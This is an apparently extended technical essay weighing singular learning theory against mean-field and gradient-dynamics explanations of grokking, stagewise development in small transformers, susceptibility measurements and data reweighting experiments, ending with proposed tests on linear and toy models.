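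The change is a first-order phase transition. Some neurons become tuned while others remain random, much as droplets form in water vapor. Each newly tuned neuron reduces the error, which weakens the benefit of tuning more, so the two minima stay almost equally deep for a while. This requires a to fall in proportion to σ². The tuned neurons come to dominate at σ² ≈ 0.175, by which point the remaining error has fallen by about 30%.

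The theory therefore predicts which features appear and at what noise level, which SLT's leading terms don't do for this network. The predicted waves match those Andrey Gromov had already found in networks trained on modular addition, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a new prediction would be. Rubin and colleagues tested their method more directly on a different task, in which 200 networks learned a cubic function of 150 inputs. The theory matched the distribution of the trained weights better as they scaled up the networks. A sharp transition developed near σ² = 0.18, and the networks learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, where a fixed kernel would need about 500,000.

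The modular calculation leaves out much of what people mean by grokking. It uses all the pairs as training data, so it has no held-out pairs and no memorizing solution. It also describes the end of a long sampling process, and the transition happens as the noise falls, not as training continues. In the forum discussion *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, one participant says that a paper on phase transitions more or less fully explains grokking on modular addition with squared error, while noting its many approximations. That would be too generous a description of the mean-field calculation by Rubin and colleagues, which doesn't explain the delay.

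### Whether a singularity controls the free energy

Vaintrob's modular addition counterexample in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* relies on a mean-field analysis. To a first approximation, every neuron's weights come from the same distribution. The leading part of the free energy then behaves as if each neuron had a fixed number of degrees of freedom. This number, calculated with an integral over the distribution, need not be rational, whereas λ always is. Vaintrob says this description holds until the number of examples is exponentially large in the number of neurons.

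If so, the free energy is proportional to the width even without a singularity. This gives another explanation for the linear growth that Cullen and colleagues measured. Vaintrob no longer regards the hackathon result as evidence for SLT in particular.

The two theories don't contradict each other mathematically, because they take different limits. In the mean-field calculation for modular addition, the width grows as the square of the number of pairs. The networks in the 100-seed experiment had 1,024 neurons and were trained on about 1,124 pairs, so they were far from SLT's limit but not clearly in the mean-field limit either.

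Vaintrob adds that experiments confirm the mean-field predictions and that estimates of λ don't level off, although SLT requires them to. The post gives no measurements for the second claim. The 200-network experiment supports the mean-field method but concerns the cubic function. To test the claim about λ on modular addition, one could measure how the estimate changes as the sampler's temperature falls. SLT predicts that the estimate settles at a fixed value once the temperature is low enough, though that temperature may be too low to reach in practice.

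### From fixed features to learned features

Another explanation is based on how the network changes during training. At first, the network behaves like a kernel method, fitting the training pairs with its initial random features. Later its features change, and the new ones work for pairs outside the training set as well. Tian (2025) develops this explanation for two-layer networks in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*.

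In the first stage, the output layer fits the training labels while the hidden layer barely changes. Almost no error then remains to change the hidden weights, but weight decay keeps the fit slightly imperfect. The small remaining gradient is proportional to the strength of the decay and contains information about the labels, so the hidden neurons begin to learn.

In the second stage, each neuron learns almost independently. Its weights w climb the function

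E(w) = ½‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²

where X holds the inputs, Y holds the labels with their averages removed, and σ is now the activation function. E is large when the neuron's output is closely related to the labels. Tian proves that, for modular addition with a squaring activation and all the pairs, every peak of this function is a wave of a single frequency. This derives the same features as the mean-field account, but from the gradient instead of the posterior.

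In the last stage, neurons with similar features push each other apart, and the gradient shifts toward the frequencies the network still lacks.

The analysis also shows that the peaks survive if the number of training pairs is at least a constant times p log p, so the required share of all pairs falls as (log p)/p. Going from p = 53 to p = 127 should roughly halve that share. Tian measured where networks with 2,048 neurons switch from memorizing to generalizing, and the boundary followed this trend for both prime and composite values of p. Because the constant is unspecified, the theory predicts how the boundary changes with p but not its location for a single p. SLT's published results for this network contain no comparable prediction.

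Weight decay provides another test. With p = 71 and 40% of the pairs, Tian's networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 and never generalized without it. In a Bayesian account, weight decay sets the width of the prior, which doesn't affect λ. However, other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay when they used a high initial learning rate or plain SGD. After these observations, Tian offered the plausible explanation that in these cases the hidden layer receives enough useful gradient before the output layer finishes fitting.

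*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* derives the delay for a wider class of losses. When weight decay is small, training first follows almost the same path as it would without decay and reaches a set of solutions. It then drifts slowly along that set toward smaller weights. The drift begins to matter after a time inversely proportional to the strength of the decay, so reducing the decay from 0.0001 to 0.00001 should lengthen the delay about tenfold. Whether the smaller weights generalize depends on the task, but the theory predicts how the timing changes with the decay. SLT's free energy formula doesn't include training time, so this prediction can't be derived from it.

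Tian's results also complicate the link between learning rate and λ. With p = 127 and only 20% of the pairs used for training, networks trained with the Adam optimizer learned the generalizing waves at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorized at 0.005. Near the minimum amount of data, larger steps can carry a neuron out of the region around a generalizing peak. If large steps generally steered networks away from memorization, as Cullen and colleagues' interpretation suggests, the higher rate should have helped. Tian didn't measure λ in these runs, so we can't tell whether the memorizing networks had a higher λ.

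The table separates results that follow from each account's equations from observations that it can only accommodate.

| Observation | SLT | Mean-field theory | Gradient dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons learn waves of one frequency | Not derived | Derived for training on all pairs | Derived for a squaring activation |
| Generalization comes long after fitting | Not derived | Not derived | Derived when weight decay is small, if smaller weights generalize |
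| Larger p requires a smaller share of the pairs | Not derived | Not derived | Rate derived, constant unknown |
| Estimated λ grows with width | Derived for generic solutions, as by parameter counting | Derived from independent neurons | Not addressed |
| Estimated λ falls during grokking | Fitted afterward | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Estimated λ grows faster with p for memorization | Growth predicted, but values off by up to a factor of two | Not addressed | Not addressed |

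## A test case: forecasting and steering what language models learn

Researchers can easily check what a network has learned about modular addition because the task has a single rule. Ordinary text has countless patterns, which a network learns in some order. Most of the work that applies SLT to this process comes from Timaeus, a research organization where Hoogland and Murfet have worked. In its early experiments, Timaeus described how small language models change during training. In later ones, it altered the training data to change what a network learns, which tests a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

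### Reading stages from the estimated λ

A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. Its attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. For *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained two small transformers. One had about 3 million parameters and learned from text. The other had about 50,000 and learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input.

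The researchers estimated λ at many points in training, smoothed the curve and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. They marked a boundary between stages wherever the curve was nearly flat. The boundaries depend on the amount of smoothing, how often λ is measured and how flat the curve has to be. Once the researchers had made these choices, a program could place the boundaries without information about the network's abilities. They then searched each stage for changes in the network's behavior and internal structure.

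| Network | Training steps | Change the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0–900 | Learns which token usually follows the current one |
| Text | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| Text | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| Text | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| Text | 17,000–50,000 | None |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
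| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalization weights fall to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continue and reach earlier layers |
| Regression | After 320,000 | None |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will come next. If "Mr. Okafor" has appeared in a story, for example, the head helps predict "Okafor" after the next "Mr."

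Eight of the ten stages had a matching change, but this is weak evidence because the stages cover the whole of training, so any change has to fall inside one of them. Some changes do begin or end at a boundary between stages, which is better evidence. For example, the text network's predictions came closest to simple two-token statistics around step 900, and removing its information about position made almost no difference before then but hurt its predictions afterward. Other matches are looser, such as attention to the previous token, which rose through both the third and fourth stages. Researchers already knew that transformers of this kind develop induction heads, so the study used known milestones to interpret the λ curve and didn't forecast new ones.

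The language model's first four stages appeared in all five training runs, each from a different random start. In the regression network, the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian revealed only one of the four stage boundaries, while the loss alone clearly showed two.

However, the sampler was far from the limit that defines λ. For the text network, nβ was about 22 and γ was 100. The formula for a bowl-shaped loss then gives a cutoff at a curvature of about 4.6, and a direction with a curvature of 1 adds only 18% of its full 1/2. The estimate can therefore change while the true λ stays the same, as in the grokking experiments. The effective dimensionality would be a fairer rival than the trace or the largest eigenvalue.

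### Whether theories of SGD expect the same curves

Theories of learning in stages predict both the rises and the order, with simple statistics before complex ones.

The falls in the estimated λ are harder to explain. They occurred in the third stage of the text network and in the third and fourth stages of the regression network. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of them an open problem. They note that deep linear networks learn increasingly complex approximations, so the theory built on those networks doesn't predict falls. The usual examples from SLT also involve a rising λ. But a smaller λ at equal loss would lower the free energy, so SLT can accommodate both rises and falls, and neither is strong evidence for it.

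The regression network's estimated λ fell while the network kept improving on typical inputs, which also counts against the proposal by Chen and colleagues that every transition in training has a Bayesian antecedent. If a later solution has both a lower loss and a smaller λ, then nL + λ log n is lower for it at every sample size above 1. Unless the constant terms favor the earlier solution, the posterior never concentrates on that solution and so never switches away from it. The network must then have passed through it because of the training dynamics.

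Theories of SGD can explain a fall in at least two ways. Noise can move a network along a set of equally good solutions toward flatter ones, as Li and colleagues proved for a simple case. In the regression network, so many normalization weights fell to zero that the output became insensitive to many other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this caused part of the fall, and it would also have lowered a count of curved directions.

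### Estimating λ for single attention heads

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied the same text network one head at a time. They estimated λ for a head by letting the sampler change only that head's weights. They could also measure the loss on a different kind of data, such as computer code.

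They grouped the 16 heads by the shape of their λ curves, and the groups matched the head types they had identified by other methods. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction, ended with lower λ estimates than heads that memorize common phrases. Among the memorizing heads, those with higher estimates had memorized more phrases. They interpreted the curves using the labels from those other methods.

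Other results were closer to forecasts. Wang and colleagues reasoned that switching from general text to code should lower λ for heads that memorize phrases rare in code and raise it for induction heads, because code often repeats names and syntax. Both predictions held. The two induction heads had almost the same λ on general text, but one had a much higher λ on code, which suggested that it specialized in patterns common in code. The researchers then disabled each head and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher λ on code, these involved more punctuation and special characters.

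The most informative forecast was about brackets, and it led Wang and colleagues to a mechanism they hadn't known about. The estimates suggested that some first-layer heads were losing information about simple phrases partway through training, although disabling those heads still made the model worse at predicting phrases. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads had started to pass information to heads in the second layer. They tested this with a separate method, cutting only the connection to a second-layer head that matches brackets. The loss on nested brackets rose, which confirmed their guess, and the effect appeared in training about when they had predicted.

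But no theorem of SLT implies this mechanism. The inference requires only that the loss be more sensitive to a head's weights when the head contributes more to the model's predictions. The Hessian trace of each head separated some of the same groups, with more noise, and so did the damage from disabling heads. On code, the trace was too noisy to be conclusive. Wang and colleagues also tried to count curved directions in the whole network, but judged the result inconclusive. One attempt used a cutoff of 500, about 100 times the cutoff implied by the earlier sampler settings for this network, so this count, the closest rival to λ, was not tested fairly.

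Heads can also specialize for reasons unrelated to λ. In the simplified model of attention studied in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), how similar two heads become depends on the strengths of two signals in the data.

### How a network responds to a change in its data

In physics, a susceptibility measures how a system responds to a small outside influence, such as how strongly a magnetic field magnetizes a material. *Structural Inference* (2025) applied the idea to language models. The system is the posterior around a trained network, and the influence is a small change in the data. If h is the size of the change and φ is some function of the parameters, the susceptibility is

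χ = (1/nβ) × d E[φ]/dh

where E is the average over the posterior. For a single head, φ is the excess loss when only that head's weights vary.

Suppose the change gives more weight to one example, whose loss is ℓ. The posterior weight of each setting depends on exp(−nβL), so changing L shifts the average of φ. If φ itself stays fixed, the derivative works out to

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if φ and ℓ − L tend to be high at the same settings. Researchers can sample the posterior once and use those samples to calculate the response to many possible changes in the data without retraining the network.

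In the text network, each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. The strongest pattern in these numbers accounts for about 96% of their variation. The second accounts for about 2%, but it separates tokens that continue a repeated sequence from other tokens, and the induction heads and their partners from the other heads. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) calculated 780,000 such sets of susceptibilities for a model with 14 million parameters and found hundreds of clusters, for patterns ranging from sentence endings to code. About half of the clusters matched features that a different method had found in a larger model of the same family. This agreement supports the measurements, but they describe a network that has already learned.

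*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* used a susceptibility to make a forecast. Its data were 16 × 16 grids in which each site is occupied with probability h. The researchers kept only grids where a connected cluster of occupied sites runs from bottom to top, and they trained a transformer to fill in the grids one site at a time. A site is critical if it must be occupied for the cluster to still reach the top. The critical sites' contribution to the susceptibility was positive at every h and larger when h was smaller. The researchers took this to mean that the network would learn about connected clusters faster from grids with a small h.

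They retrained the network with more weight on either small or large values of h. As they had forecast, it learned to generate tall clusters faster when small values had more weight and more slowly when large values did.

Simpler measures did less well. The loss didn't rise or fall steadily with h, and the size of its gradient was too noisy to rank the values of h. A third measure compared the gradient of the loss at each h with the gradient at critical sites. It ranked the values consistently, but its sign changed twice while the network was learning about clusters. So a theory based on gradients came close to the same forecast. One could also have guessed this forecast from the data. When h is small, a random grid seldom has a connecting cluster, so keeping only the grids that have one makes the data differ more from random noise.

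The same study trained a network to simulate 64 colliding particles. The susceptibility of its attention heads to the total collision force switched from positive to negative just as the network's errors on colliding particles dropped rapidly. The susceptibility of the whole network showed no such change. The sign change tracked an ability that the researchers could measure directly, but it did not forecast when that ability would appear. The researchers did not systematically check whether their results depended on the sampler's settings.

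### Working backward from a goal to the data

*Patterning* (January 2026) reverses the calculation. Let μ be a list of posterior averages that describe the network, and let χ now be a table with one row for each average and one column for each example. For small changes,

dμ = χ dh

The researchers choose the change dμ that they want and solve for the data:

dh = χ† dμ

Here χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ. If any change in the data can produce the desired effect, χ† gives the smallest one. Suppose one feature of the network moves by 10 units for each unit of change in its matching data pattern, and another moves by 0.5. Moving the first feature by one unit takes a change of 0.1 in the data, and moving the second by the same amount takes a change of 2.

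The first experiment targeted induction heads. The researchers used the second pattern of susceptibilities to find tokens that continue a repeated sequence. They multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1 (the control), 2 or 4 and trained four networks with each factor. With a factor of 0, induction heads hardly formed. Larger factors made them form earlier and respond more strongly. Networks with a factor of 4 often had three induction heads, while the controls usually had one and sometimes two.

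The forecast was correct, but almost any theory would have predicted the same result. A network is unlikely to learn to continue repeated sequences if they don't count toward its loss. A simple rule for spotting repetition also picks out much the same tokens as the susceptibilities do, and measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the network.

### Steering between two rules

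The second experiment is more demanding because two solutions fit the training data equally well. The task is to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. The training data leave out sequences such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an invalid order. A network can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two totals. Testing the network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because it will accept them only if it compares totals.

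Since both rules give zero training loss, the researchers assumed that the posterior would favor the one with the smaller λ. They used the susceptibility of each solution's excess loss to predict how a change in the data would affect its λ. If the two rows of the table are uncorrelated and equal in size, the best change gives each example a weight proportional to

χ(counting) − χ(nesting)

They calculated susceptibilities for 1,024 training sequences. They compared the averages for three networks that got about 91% of the omitted sequences right with those for three that got between 0% and 11% right. Two kinds of sequence stood out:

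- "Almost nested" sequences are valid except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. The researchers expected these to raise λ for the nesting rule.
- "Almost equal" sequences have totals that differ by two and spend at least as many steps with closing parentheses ahead as with opening ones ahead. The researchers expected these to raise λ for the counting rule.

The researchers used some judgment in the selection. They set aside some correctly nested sequences because these were harder to interpret, even though their gaps were slightly more extreme than those of the almost-equal sequences.

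They then built two new datasets by replacing some of the 100,000 invalid sequences, in one with about 37,000 almost-nested sequences and in the other with about twice as many almost-equal ones. They trained 100 networks on each new dataset and on the original.

| Training data | Expected effect | Change in estimated λ | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | — | — | 31.0% |
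| More almost-nested sequences | Favors counting | Rises for nesting, hardly changes for counting | 0.4% |
| More almost-equal sequences | Favors nesting | Falls for both, much more for nesting | 49.7% |

The researchers chose the sequences before they retrained the networks, so this was an advance prediction. Both shifts went the expected way, but the almost-equal data worked by making nesting easier, although the plan was to make counting harder. *Patterning* suggests that the change in the data may have been too large for a formula that assumes small changes.

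A rival theory could have predicted both shifts from how hard each example is. The totals differ by exactly two in both kinds of added sequence, so the two kinds should be about equally hard for a network that compares totals. Nesting errors are harder to detect in almost-nested sequences, which go wrong only at the end, than in almost-equal ones, which often go wrong early and stay wrong for longer. Almost-nested sequences should therefore discourage the nesting rule, and almost-equal ones should encourage it. This account also explains why the estimated λ changed mostly for nesting.

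*Patterning* compares the new datasets only with the original. It doesn't test random changes of the same size, examples a person picks by thinking about the two rules, or influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a network's predictions. Any of these comparisons would help show whether susceptibilities add something.

It also tests only the direction of the shift, although SLT implies a size too. With 200,000 training examples, a difference of 1 in λ changes the posterior odds by a factor of 200,000. On the original data, about three in ten networks seem to have learned nesting. If SGD sampled from the posterior and the constants were equal, a difference in λ of only about 0.07 would produce that split. Comparing the measured gaps in λ with the shares of networks would have been a much more severe test.

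### Whether λ changed at all

*Patterning* states that a change in the data changes λ at each solution. Reweighting the examples can't do this if training loss is zero, as the paper assumes. If a solution has zero loss on every sequence, the excess loss near it is a weighted sum of terms that are never negative. The almost-nested dataset multiplies the weights of different sequences by factors between roughly 0.6 and 70, so the excess loss at every nearby setting changes by a factor in the same range. In the volume law, this can change the constant c but not λ or m. Trained networks may depart from this result because a real classifier's loss is never exactly zero, but then they also violate the premise that both solutions fit perfectly.

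The estimates can still change. The sampler used nβ = 100 and γ = 500, which puts the cutoff at a curvature of 5. If the new data raise a direction's curvature from 5 to 10, that direction's contribution to the estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.33, while its contribution to the true λ stays at 0.5. The constant term in the free energy rises by about 0.35, so the new data could favor one rule by changing only that term.

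A related problem is that the covariance formula leaves out a term, because it keeps φ fixed at the original loss while λ under the new data depends on the new loss. For a bowl-shaped loss without the sampler's pull, the missing term exactly cancels the covariance, as it must if λ doesn't change. This omission may be another reason why the almost-equal data moved the estimates in an unplanned way.

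There is also a more direct way to choose the data. When we give more weight to an example, the free energy of a solution changes at the rate

nβ E[ℓ − L]

where E is the average over the posterior near that solution. To favor nesting, we would add examples whose average loss is lower near the nesting solution than near the counting solution. This follows from the definition of free energy and requires neither λ nor a covariance. Any Bayesian theory could have used it to design the experiment.

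### Whether the credit belongs to SLT

Vaintrob makes this point more generally in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. In physics terms, the estimated λ is a heat capacity, which relates a system's average energy to its temperature. Here, the excess loss corresponds to energy and 1/(nβ) to temperature. Physicists can measure heat capacities and susceptibilities in systems without singularities. Vaintrob admires the work on attention heads and susceptibilities but thinks it relies only on standard links between information theory, thermodynamics and Bayesian learning. None of it assumes that a singularity controls the posterior at the temperatures the researchers use. He would call the work a thermodynamic interpretation of machine learning.

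The best reply is that researchers learned from SLT what to measure and why it should matter. Vaintrob grants that Watanabe first discovered some of these links while studying singular models. λ also captures degeneracy that the Hessian misses, as with the loss w⁴. *Patterning* also takes from SLT the principle that λ decides between two solutions that fit equally well, a role that a general theory of posteriors doesn't single out λ to play.

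According to this reply, SLT deserves credit for suggesting the experiments. It would also deserve credit for the results if they depended on the exponent λ, but none of these experiments shows that they do. The work on heads and susceptibilities needs only a posterior and a loss. The explanation of the bracket experiment does use λ, but the constant terms or the path of training could have produced the same result.

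Failures would have been just as hard to attribute to SLT. If the stages hadn't matched any behavior, the sampler or the choice of behaviors could have been at fault. *Patterning* explicitly assumes that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favors, and it counts its success as further evidence for this. If the retrained networks hadn't shifted, that assumption could have been wrong rather than SLT.

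Watanabe's theorems are true wherever their conditions hold, but the claim that λ determines which of two equally good solutions a network learns could be wrong. It would be wrong if the odds of learning each solution changed greatly while λ stayed the same. This happened in the bracket task, if both solutions really do have zero loss.

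## Experiments that could separate the theories

The bracket task left open whether λ determines which solution a network learns, partly because nobody had derived λ for either rule. Researchers can calculate λ exactly for some smaller models, so they could write down each theory's prediction before training the model. They have already run parts of the three tests below.

### Test 1: the error of a linear network

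A network with ten inputs, ten hidden neurons, ten outputs and no activation function multiplies its input by one 10 × 10 matrix and then by another, so it can compute any linear map from ten numbers to ten numbers. Training it is matrix factorization again, except that the data cover all 100 entries of the target matrix.

Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives the exact λ for linear networks of any depth:

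λ = (r(H_in + H_out) − r²)/2 + S²/(4ℓ) − Q/4 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ)

Here r is the rank of the target matrix, H_in and H_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs, and ℓ is the number of weight matrices. Subtracting r from the width of every layer, including the input and output, gives a set of numbers whose sum is S and whose squares sum to Q. The remainder from dividing S by ℓ is a. A layer much wider than the others drops out of the last three terms.

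If the target is always zero, then r = 0, S = 30, Q = 300, ℓ = 2 and a = 0, and the formula gives 900/8 − 300/4 = 37.5. Aoyagi and Watanabe solved the two-matrix case in 2005. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* quotes their result for a zero target as 3d²/8 when every layer has the same even width d. For d = 10, this is also 37.5. The paper's own, more general upper bound is looser, at 50.

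We can also get 37.5 by counting directions. The product of the two matrices is zero if the second maps every output of the first to zero. If the first has rank k and the second has rank 10 − k, the loss curves in 100 − k(10 − k) directions. That is 100 for k = 0 and 75 for k = 5, and half of 75 is 37.5. These families of solutions all meet where every weight is zero, and the Hessian has rank 0 there.

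The table compares λ with three simpler counts. The Hessian column uses the solution with the smallest weights.

| Rank of target | λ | Half the dimension of the function space | Half the Hessian rank | Half the parameter count | λ/n for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0.00375 |
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 9.5 | 100 | 0.0040 |
| 2 | 42 | 50 | 18 | 100 | 0.0042 |
| 5 | 47 | 50 | 37.5 | 100 | 0.0047 |
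| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.0050 |

For a zero target and 10,000 examples, SLT therefore predicts an excess loss of 0.00375. Putting the other counts in place of λ would give 0.005, 0 and 0.01. The Bayesian half of the test has three steps:

1. Generate 10,000 examples with independent inputs of variance 1, and add noise of variance 1 to each output. Give the target singular values of 0 or 1, to avoid the trouble that power-law targets cause.
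2. Sample the posterior and average the matrices that the sampled networks compute. Half the squared distance from this average to the target, summed over the entries, is very nearly the excess loss.
3. Repeat with about 25 datasets for each rank, which should bring the standard error down to about 0.00014, and then with larger and smaller datasets.

Watanabe's theorem guarantees the result for large enough n, so this half of the test can't refute it, but the test can show whether 10,000 examples are enough. If the error for a zero target stayed near 0.005 and fell toward λ/n only with far more data, the objection about sample size would hold even for a network with 200 parameters. A match with λ/n would favor SLT over the parameter count and the Hessian at zero weights, but not over the parameter-function map, which describes the same posterior.

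Gradient descent, run until the training loss stops falling, normally reaches the least-squares solution, the one matrix that fits the noisy data best. That matrix fits the noise in all 100 entries, so its expected excess loss is 0.005 whatever the rank of the target. This figure is the same under every theory, so training a network this far can't separate them. It does show that a fully trained network doesn't always predict as well as the posterior average.

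Stopping training early is more informative. Suppose the target has rank one and strength 1, and every component starts at 0.001. The network then reaches half the real component's strength at time 3.5, according to the growth equation for learning in stages. The strongest component due only to noise has a strength of about 0.06, and the network reaches half of that at about time 33. A network stopped at time 10 has learned the real component and little else, so its excess loss should be about 0.001, a quarter of the Bayesian learner's 0.004. If the early-stopped networks did this well, λ would be a poor guide to their test loss.

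The closest published experiments check estimates of λ instead of test loss. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) compares such estimates with the exact values for reduced-rank regression, statisticians' name for the two-matrix model. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, report an early version of the tests on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also found that the fast sampler agreed closely with a slower, exactly corrected one on a small ReLU network and datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. They say it is unknown whether the link between λ and generalization holds outside the Bayesian setting. Measuring the test loss of the same linear networks would take little extra work.

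### Test 2: two solutions with equal loss

The second test asks directly whether a smaller λ makes a solution more likely. One parameter w and two inputs are enough:

f(x₁, x₂) = (w + 1)(w − 1)²x₁ + wx₂

During training, x₂ and the target are always zero. Both w = −1 and w = 1 fit the training data perfectly, but they give opposite answers once x₂ is not zero. Near w = −1, the excess loss grows as the square of the distance from that point, so λ = 1/2. Near w = 1, it grows as the fourth power of the distance, so λ = 1/4.

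If the prior is flat between −2 and 2, and x₁ and the noise both have variance 1, the posterior odds in favor of w = 1 are roughly 2.4 × n^(1/4), ignoring random differences between datasets. The posterior probability of w = 1 is then about 88% with 100 examples, 96% with 10,000 and 99% with a million.

Gradient descent with tiny steps moves downhill on the loss. Between the two solutions, the loss peaks at w = −1/3, so if the starting points are spread evenly between −2 and 2, 58% of runs end at w = 1. More data hardly changes this percentage.

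How fast the odds grow with sample size n is a better test than the odds at any one n. Constant terms multiply the odds by a factor that doesn't depend on n, so they can't produce steady growth. A theory that counts curved directions would also favor w = 1, where the curvature is zero, but it would predict that the odds grow as n^(1/2). Going from 100 to 10,000 examples would then multiply the odds by 10, instead of the factor of about 3 that singular learning theory predicts.

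A full experiment could go like this:

1. Choose a model with two solutions that fit equally well but behave differently on other inputs.
2. Derive λ for both and record which should win. Record what curvature predicts too.
3. Train about a thousand networks at each of several dataset sizes and count how many reach each solution.
4. Repeat with larger and smaller initial weights.
5. Run the same experiment on a pair of solutions with equal λ, as a control.

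The second step has become easier. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact local λ for any two-parameter model in a bounded number of steps. With three parameters, λ and curvature can favor opposite solutions. Suppose the loss is a² near one solution and u⁴ + v⁴ + w⁴ near the other. The first has λ = 1/2 and one curved direction, and the second has λ = 3/4 and none, so SLT favors the first while a count of curved directions favors the second.

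SLT's implications are less clear for SGD than for the posterior. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) model late training as diffusion through a porous material and conclude that, with reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior, if it settles at all. A tempered posterior behaves as if the dataset had a different size. Mandt and colleagues calculated that, in curved directions, this size depends on the ratio of the batch size B to the learning rate η, not on the real number of examples. The experimenter should therefore vary B/η as well as n. If the odds did not grow with either, or if they favored the solution with the larger λ, that would count against the claim that λ determines which solution SGD learns.

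### What SGD has done so far

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* comes closest to this experiment, using models with one or two parameters. In the first case, one minimum had curvature and the other had none. With a large enough learning rate, every run crossed the ridge to the minimum without curvature, which also had the smaller λ. The share of runs still at the curved minimum fell exponentially with time. The learning rate and the sharpness of the curved minimum mattered most, while batch size had little effect.

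In the second case, neither minimum had curvature. The posterior moved to the minimum with the smaller λ as data accumulated, but SGD runs that started near the other minimum stayed there.

In two further cases, a line of perfect solutions led to a more degenerate point, which had a smaller λ, with no ridge in the way. SGD moved along the line to that point when the loss curved across the line. When the loss had no such curvature, the runs stayed spread out along the line, because the noise from random batches was proportional to the Hessian in these models and vanished wherever the curvature did. This dependence on curvature favors theories based on curvature and noise over SLT. However, these were tiny models whose output was linear in the data, and networks with many parameters may give SGD more ways to reach a smaller λ.

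*Learning the identity* (2026) provides a control. Its simplest network multiplies its input by two numbers, a and b, and learns to copy the input from noisy examples. Any pair with ab = 1 is a perfect solution. All these pairs compute the same function and have λ = 1/2, so SLT's leading terms favor none of them. Yet SGD drifts along the curve to a = b = 1 or a = b = −1, where the variance of its gradient is lowest on the curve. That variance is proportional to a² + b², which is 2 at those points and 4.25 at a = 2, b = 0.5. Without such a control, a researcher could attribute to λ a preference caused by gradient noise.

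Of the experiments on ordinary networks, the bracket experiment in *Patterning* comes closest to separating the theories. The paper cites earlier work on the same task by Li and colleagues, who found that the share of networks learning each rule depends on the architecture, regularization and random initial weights. A new run could use the same examples and change only the scale of the initial weights.

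### Changing the scale of the initial weights

Initialization is a hard case for SLT because the width of the prior affects only the constant term of the free energy. Aoyagi proves this by showing that any smooth positive prior lies between two positive constants near a solution, so replacing one such prior with another multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor.

Kernel and mean-field theories easily handle the effect of initial weight size on training. On the AXRP podcast, Filan described this effect in deep linear networks. When the initial weights are large, a good solution is close by and training resembles kernel regression, but when they are near zero, the network jumps from one plateau to the next. He asked whether SLT could help explain this difference.

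Murfet hadn't considered the question before and answered tentatively that the constant term might account for the effect. In the polygon network, that term was large enough to matter at the sample sizes in the experiments. It could favor some regions over others across a wide range of n, perhaps including the range researchers normally use, though it wouldn't change what happens at very large n.

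If Murfet is right, changing the standard deviation σ of a Gaussian prior should shift the log odds between two solutions by the same amount at every large number of examples n. The prior adds R²/(2σ²) to the free energy of a solution at distance R from the origin. A solution at R = 2 therefore gets 6 more than one at R = 1 if σ = 0.5, but only about 0.4 more if σ = 2. If the farther solution's λ is lower by 1/4, that reduces its free energy by only 2.3 relative to the nearer one at 10,000 examples, so the narrower prior could make the nearer solution more probable.

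In the one-parameter model, both solutions lie at distance 1 from the origin, so changing σ from 0.5 to 2 hardly affects the posterior odds. But gradient descent with tiny steps would reach w = 1 in 75% of runs with σ = 0.5 and 57% with σ = 2. If trained networks showed that drop, the constant term couldn't explain it, because that term favors neither solution.

Furman and Lau trained a deep linear network from very small initial weights. Its estimated λ rose each time the loss dropped and the rank of the learned matrix increased. They point out that the loss and a simple measure of the matrix already showed these changes. Theories of learning in stages also predict this result, so it can't favor SLT over them. Kernel theory, unlike SLT's leading terms, predicts that the plateaus in the loss disappear when the initial weights are large.

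### Test 3: the same functions with different parameters

Some theories rank functions by simplicity, regardless of how a network encodes them. An experimenter can separate their predictions from those based on λ by changing the parameterization while keeping the set of functions the same. A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse would not separate them because, as Cullen and colleagues note, λ stays the same under any such change.

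Writing each entry of a single 10 × 10 matrix as w³ can change the learning coefficient λ without changing the set of functions the model can represent. Every matrix still has exactly one setting of the parameters, so the model has no redundancy. But an entry whose target is zero now contributes 1/6 to λ instead of 1/2, because its squared error is w⁶. Changing the depth or width of a linear network also preserves the set of functions, as long as no layer is narrower than ten.

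| Parameterization of a 10 × 10 matrix | λ for a zero target | λ for a full-rank target with no zero entries | Excess loss for a zero target, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
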